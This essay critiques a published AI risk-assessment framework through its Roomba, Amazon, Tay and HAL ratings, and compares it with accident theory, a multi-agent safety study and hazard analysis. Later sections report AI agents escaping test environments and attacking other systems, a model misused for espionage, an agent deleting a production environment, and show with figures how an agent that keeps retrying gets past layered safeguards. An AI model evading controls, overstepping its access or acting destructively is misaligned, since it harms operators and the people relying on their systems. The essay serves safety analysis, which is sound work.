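All five targets in the journal article receive a potential damage rating of L2, although their maximum damage ranges from nothing to $10 billion. Better editing would not fix this problem, because Williams and Yampolskiy followed their own table correctly. The table gives L2 to every target with low energy and a low or medium knowledge gap, and all five meet those conditions.

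The rating of 2 means the victims are users or staff, which is wrong for at least one target. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that someone who manipulated Amazon's recommendations over a long period could cause unemployment by drawing customers away from particular producers. The people who lost their jobs would be bystanders, and significant damage to bystanders is supposed to require an ethics committee.

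Williams and Yampolskiy still recommend an ethics committee for Amazon, but for a strange reason. They give the algorithm a 2 for goal complexity because it is a black box and might misbehave in confusing ways. But that scale measures whether a program will seek subgoals or hack its reward, and an opaque program need not do either.

Tay's damage is low in the table and high in the recommendations, but both ratings can be correct because the framework has two measures of damage with almost the same name. "Damage potential" comes from imagining an attacker, while "potential damage to other parties" comes from energy and the knowledge gap. Williams and Yampolskiy use damage potential for the rule on conventional safeguards, which is the more sensible choice.

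HAL's ratings are even odder. Its control of life support gets L2, although the lives of all the astronauts are at stake. Its relations with the crew get M4, which on the framework's scale means that the victims are in future generations. Ranking HAL's three targets by this rating would put relations with the crew first and life support last.

The energy score is part of the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy list space travel as high energy, but they rate HAL's life support as low and its navigation as medium. The low score for life support is defensible, because the assessor scores each target separately and an air system uses far less energy than an engine. The medium score for steering a spaceship is harder to defend. A high score would raise navigation to H3, but the 3 would still stand for bystanders, and there are none around a ship in deep space.

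The HAL case also shows a weakness in rating each target separately. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that a main problem was giving an opaque and highly trusted AI unrestricted control of every part of the ship. Each row of the table covers only one part, so no row can show this problem.

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend regular monitoring of HAL and an easier way to shut it down, and they concede that these might not have prevented the deaths. But under their own rules there should also be a non-AI backup, because HAL has a correctability of 0 and the crew need life support at all times. They also rate HAL's autonomy and goal complexity at "2 or 3", which is enough to require an air gap and strict protocols.

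Williams and Yampolskiy recognize that those levels rely on hindsight, and they offer a "more fair" set of scores from before the mission. In that set HAL's escape potential falls from 2 to 0 because its engineers had said it was perfectly safe, so the score just repeats the manufacturer's assurance. The framework is meant to rate systems before they fail, which makes this reliance on the manufacturer more worrying than any of the slips.

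### What happened to the maximum damage estimates

The Roomba and Amazon estimates are a fairer test than the Tay case, because Williams and Yampolskiy apparently wrote them before they knew of any relevant incident. They later added a note to each estimate.

Williams and Yampolskiy imagined an attacker using a Roomba to knock over furniture, or driving it down the stairs or into water, at an average cost of a few hundred dollars. Their note reports that a similar robot later got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, which was more harm than they had thought possible.

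The incident was in fact six years old. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) describes how a robot vacuum sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old South Korean woman who had lain down for a nap while it was running. She could not switch it off, and four firefighters had to free her. She lost some hair but was otherwise fine. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) includes a statement from iRobot, which makes the Roomba, that the robot was not a Roomba.

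The framework tells assessors to include harm to people, so one could blame the assessors rather than the method. Williams and Yampolskiy mention, under the knowledge gap, that the robot might kill very small pets, but they leave this out of the estimate. Still, the method relies entirely on what the assessor happens to imagine. It has no step for looking up past accidents, and a search would have turned up this one.

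The unit is unclear too. The Roomba figure is for one robot, while the Amazon figure covers all its customers. At $200 each, the same fault in a million robots would come to $200 million.

The incident also casts doubt on the Roomba's perfect score for correctability. Williams and Yampolskiy gave it a 5 because the owner can reset or replace the robot, or clean the floor by hand, but none of these helps someone whose hair is caught in the machine. Tay's score, on the other hand, seems too low. They write that switching Tay off had no practical downside, which by their definition means high correctability, yet they give it a 2, the same as Amazon, which would lose a large part of its marketing if it switched its system off. Perhaps they were thinking of the tweets that people had already read, but they don't say so. Correctability seems to cover both how easily someone can replace the AI and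 how easily someone can stop or undo the harm, and it would be better to score these separately.

The Amazon estimate did better. Williams and Yampolskiy imagined an attacker who recommended cleaners that give off toxic fumes when mixed, or medicines that are deadly together. They later found that Amazon had already made dangerous suggestions, presumably without malicious interference.

One such case had been public since September 2017. Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017) carried a Reuters report that Britain's Channel 4 News had found Amazon's "Frequently bought together" feature grouping items that could be used to make explosives. Techdirt's *British News Channel Touts Amazon Bomb Materials Moral Panic* (2017) dismissed the story and attributed the pairings to hobbyists and school laboratories. That may well explain why the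 algorithm made the pairings, but the list would be just as useful to someone building a bomb.

This case is consistent with the estimate, which allowed for many deaths. If anything, it supports imagining an attacker as a way of finding hazards, since an ordinary algorithm produced much the same kind of hazard without one. It fits the L2 rating less well, because the victims of a bomb would mostly be bystanders.

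Real people attacked Tay. Three of the eight malicious incidents that Williams and Yampolskiy counted in the public database involved people manipulating AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. For a public chatbot, the maximum damage is therefore closer to a prediction of what will happen than to a remote upper limit.

### What the lists bring out

The simplest parts of the framework hold up best in these cases. The Roomba acts within seconds and may go unchecked for weeks, so it could vacuum up a small valuable item long before anyone noticed. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend warning owners about this so that they check the bag when something goes missing. Such a warning takes almost no effort. The medium rating for system accidents leads to a more doubtful suggestion, adding Wi-Fi with an interface for mapping and control. The added connection increases coupling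 by their own definition and could give an attacker a way in.

The paper lists two targets for Amazon, which separates two problems that need different safeguards. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that staff moderate the most frequent recommendations and that users report dangerous pairings. User reports seem more likely than moderation to catch something like the explosives, since pages for specific chemicals probably get few visitors. But neither measure would reveal a slow shift in what millions of people buy, because each recommendation could look harmless.

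The intervention indicators are also the most informative part of HAL's assessment. HAL can act on any part of the ship within milliseconds, its operators barely understand it, weeks pass between checks, and nobody can correct it if it fails. Those four entries are enough to show that the crew should not depend on HAL for their air, but the L2 rating for life support makes the risk look small.

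## How well do accident models of this kind apply to advanced AI?

Maas had applied Perrow's theory to AI before the framework was published. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators cannot see inside a neural network, and when the whole system goes wrong they often cannot tell whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data or an attack. AI also acts fast, especially in large networks or in competition with other AI, so an error can spread before anyone stops it.

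Maas allows for exceptions. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does harm, but a slow human organization has to act on its advice, so someone has time to notice. Human approval is a much weaker safeguard when decisions are fast. Maas cites the semi-autonomous Patriot air defenses that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War to show how operators nominally in control can approve a machine's mistakes out of habit.

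Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, also considered AI complex, but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected coupling to increase. They disagree with Maas mostly about what counts as coupling. Maas looked at speed and at the links between an AI and everything around it, while Bianchi and colleagues mainly looked at links between models. Bianchi and colleagues weren't consistent, though, since they also called voice assistants tightly coupled to services such as credit cards, after children had used Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge.

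They proposed adding two properties to Perrow's pair. The first is availability, because almost anyone can run an AI model but very few organizations can build a reactor. Availability matters even if each installation is fairly safe. If the chance of a serious accident is one in 10,000 per installation per year, 100 installations will have about one accident a century, and a million will have about 100 a year. The second property is incompleteness. AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail in unfamiliar conditions. This property partly overlaps with Williams and Yampolskiy's knowledge gap.

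The forecast about coupling has held up well. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work toward a goal. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Agents that work on live systems are tightly coupled to them, because each command takes effect at once and can change what the agent reads next.

The evidence from actual outages is less clear. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website failed several times in one week. According to Wharton's article *Governing AI Agents*, one outage lasted six hours and blocked checkout, account access and pricing for millions of customers. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. The outage shows how tightly coupled the website is,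 but it doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

### Rating a coding agent

Williams and Yampolskiy did not rate any system like the coding agents of 2026, so the scores below are only an illustration. The scores are for an agent that maintains a company's software and has access to the internet and to the company's production database (the live one that customers depend on).

| Property | Score | Reason |
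|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Commands take effect at once |
| Observability | 2 | Engineers can read the commands but not the model's inner workings |
| Human attention | Under an hour a day | The company uses the agent to save its engineers' time |
| Correctability | 1 or 4 | 4 if there is a recent backup that the agent cannot reach, otherwise 1 |
| Coupling | High | The website, billing and other programs all rely on the database |
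| Interactions | Complex | The agent changes code and data that it later reads |
| Energy level | Low | Everything runs on ordinary computers |
| Knowledge gap | Medium or high | Agents are in wide use, but their behavior is hard to predict |

High coupling and complex interactions make the system accident risk catastrophic. The potential damage rating is M4 if the knowledge gap is high and L2 if it is medium. A high score for the gap seems better because wide use increases it unless understanding keeps up. But Williams and Yampolskiy gave Tay a medium score even though companies had very little experience with chatbots on that scale, so another assessor could defend a medium score here.

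Neither M4 (medium damage to future generations) nor L2 (low damage to users) describes the danger well, because the most likely serious accident is the loss or exposure of every customer's records. The choice between them also has little practical effect. M4 can trigger the rule that requires an ethics committee, but the agent already needs an ethics board because its autonomy is at least 2.

The rule for level 3 matters much more, because it requires an air gap if any of the AI safety levels is 3 or may reach 3. For escape potential, level 3 means the AI has the ability and the drive to break through most security. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy knew of no AI that could establish a lasting presence on other computers. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and an Anthropic model attempted an attack on real software during a security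 test, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. These cases are enough to say that an agent may reach level 3, though they don't prove that agents can defeat *most* security.

So the framework recommends an air gap, but the agent cannot do its intended work without the internet and the live database. The framework has no intermediate measure, although several exist. The company could let the agent work on a copy of the database, or withhold permission to delete records. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen before important operations, which loosens the coupling by giving a person time to think. This is sensible for rare, drastic commands, but if the screen appears hundreds of times a day, people will probably approve requests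 out of habit, like the operators Maas describes.

The rule looks even stranger on the anthropomorphization scale, because a chatbot that passes for human in text would also need an air gap, even with no access to anything important.

### An AI that works around its safeguards

I think the most important objection to using accident models for advanced AI is that a capable AI agent may have a goal that conflicts with its operators' wishes, and may look for ways around the safeguards. Perrow's theory is about parts that fail and interact, such as a stuck valve, which has no goal and won't look for another way to drain a reactor after an operator closes the backup valve.

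Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat this kind of misalignment as a separate pathway from human misuse, organizational failure and competitive deployment, because each may have different causes and need different safeguards. They add that the AI needn't be hostile. More resources or continued operation could help it complete an ordinary task, though not every capable AI will necessarily seek them.

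Layers of protection are less reassuring against an agent that searches for holes in them than against random faults. Suppose that three independent barriers each stop 90 percent of failures. A random fault gets past all three once in a thousand times. But if an agent can try each barrier 20 times, with the same one-in-ten chance on every attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of getting past any given barrier and a 68 percent chance of getting past all three. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

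An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, objects to calling an agent's behavior "autonomous" because the word hides people's responsibility. When an agent deletes a production environment, the article argues, the cause is the permissions people defined, the training process they designed and the deployment they authorized. This is a good argument about blame, and it fits an agent that misuses access its operators gave it. It is less helpful for the agents that left their test environments, because they did things that the people running the tests had tried to prevent. Those people were still responsible, but you could not have predicted what happened from the permissions they had granted.

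Williams and Yampolskiy anticipated part of the objection. They added the AI safety levels because traditional risk analysis doesn't cover the dangers of intelligent AI, and they recommend treating an AI at level 2 as a weak human adversary. But they keep these levels separate from the ratings of the surrounding system, and a capable agent can change most of those ratings:

- The assessor lists the targets that the AI's output can affect, but an agent that gets past security can reach targets that are not on the list.
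- Coupling depends on existing connections, and the agent may create new ones.
- Correctability assumes that operators can switch the AI off or restore a backup, which the agent may be able to prevent.
- Maximum damage assumes a human attacker, so it is no longer an upper limit if the AI is a better hacker than the human whom the assessor imagined.

The framework does not require the assessor to revise these entries when the AI safety levels are high. Scoring the AI first would partly fix this, because the assessor could then list the targets that the AI might reach without permission.

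Williams and Yampolskiy expect accidents to stay well below the maximum damage because few recorded incidents were malicious. The objection also affects this reasoning. Of their eight malicious cases, six involved people, including two hacks and a fake video of a public official. The AI itself could count as the malicious agent in only two. One was a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower players, and the other was a group of Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits.

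That count dates from April 2021 and covers only reported incidents, so it was never a reliable estimate of how often malice occurs, and it is even less reliable for agents. In November 2025, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for cyber espionage, a plainly malicious case. The escapes from test environments are harder to classify. They were accidents because the evaluators meant no harm, but the agents carried out attacks that looked deliberate, and an accident of that kind could come much closer to the maximum damage.

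### Organizations of people and agents

Accident theory may be more useful for understanding the organizations that use AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must function as a high reliability organization, and that an organization that cannot become highly reliable should not deploy the AI system.

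Dietterich's example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but 2,451 of its alarms, or 91 percent, were false. Dietterich thought that careful procedures, such as having a person check every alarm, could make this use reliable. An officer with a body camera who is facing someone thought to be armed has no time for such checks. By the same reasoning, a company with nobody who could repair its database shouldn't give a coding agent permission to change it. This reasoning gives a clearer test of when not to use AI than anything in the framework.

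Dietterich also wanted AI to watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and to halt operations when it found them. That is a risky power to give to an AI whose goals are in doubt. A more basic difficulty is that AI developers lack the almost complete understanding of their technology that the classic high reliability organizations had.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are already drifting toward failure. They use the idea of the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the Challenger disaster. When people break a safety norm and nothing bad happens, they gradually come to treat the violation as normal. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Barkett and colleagues identify four causes. Commercial pressure puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution, past success creates false confidence,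 divisions within the organization keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside oversight loses its independence.

This resembles practical drift, except that practical drift begins with tight written procedures, and AI companies had no mature procedures to drift from. Barkett and colleagues point out that current industry practice becomes the standard in a new technology, so a dangerous practice may never look like a deviation.

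Their evidence that this is happening is suggestive at best. The three disasters they chose can show how normalization works but not how often it leads to disaster. They admit that resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies are just as consistent with companies learning from experience. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether policies change in response to new safety information, as they should if companies are learning, or follow moves by competitors, as they should if deviance is becoming normal.

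There is better evidence about organizations made up of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The experiments covered five models from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model to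 see which the agents favored.

Teams usually made less safe choices than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and one to five points for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So an operator cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

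To find the cause, the researchers then had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, across all five models, and how much of the improvement these three behaviors explain.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
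|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that much of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent sticks to its own task and leaves the safety of the whole system to others. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious. Only the two together worked reliably, and even then an eight-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

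The failed measures bear on the old debate about who should be in charge. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system, much as an aircraft carrier lets any seaman call off a landing, did not reliably help. Neither did reviews of each coder's work, which are a form of redundancy. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager centralized the decisions, as Williams and Yampolskiy would advise, but it didn't reliably help either. The successful arrangement gave one agent both a view of the whole system and the power to fix any part of it, which is much more specific than "centralized control".

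There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The three behaviors also explained much less of the gap in the news task. Most importantly, all the agents were cooperative. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its team might share any hidden goal the others have, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work against their operators.

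### Hazard analysis

The main alternative to the framework comes from Leveson's school of safety engineering. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this field, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by Kroll, Smart and colleagues, applies it to current AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues object to the idea that disasters result from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting.

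Hazard analysis begins with the losses to prevent and works back to hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Engineers then redesign the system to remove each hazard, or add controls that return the system to a safe state. For the coding agent, one loss would be the permanent destruction of customer records. A hazard would be any state in which the agent can delete both the records and every backup. The company could remove that hazard by keeping a backup under an account the agent cannot use.

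This is more useful than a catastrophic rating because it identifies what to change. It also applies when no part has failed. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. The fault was in choosing to predict costs, and predicting them more accurately would not have fixed it.

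Hazard analysis takes more work than filling in a few tables, and it doesn't give a quick way to compare many systems. It is also difficult to apply to capable agents. Kroll and colleagues warn that designers often assume a smaller range of behavior than the real system can produce, and that mistake is easier to make with an agent that finds its own way around security. They reject discussions of risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from real systems. That position is hard to maintain after the test escapes of 2026, because those agents were part of real systems and their behavior was part of the hazard.

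Williams and Yampolskiy hoped that others would apply their framework to real systems and find out where it helps. Two later papers, one by Bianchi and colleagues and one by Barkett and colleagues, apply the same accident theories to AI but do not cite the framework.
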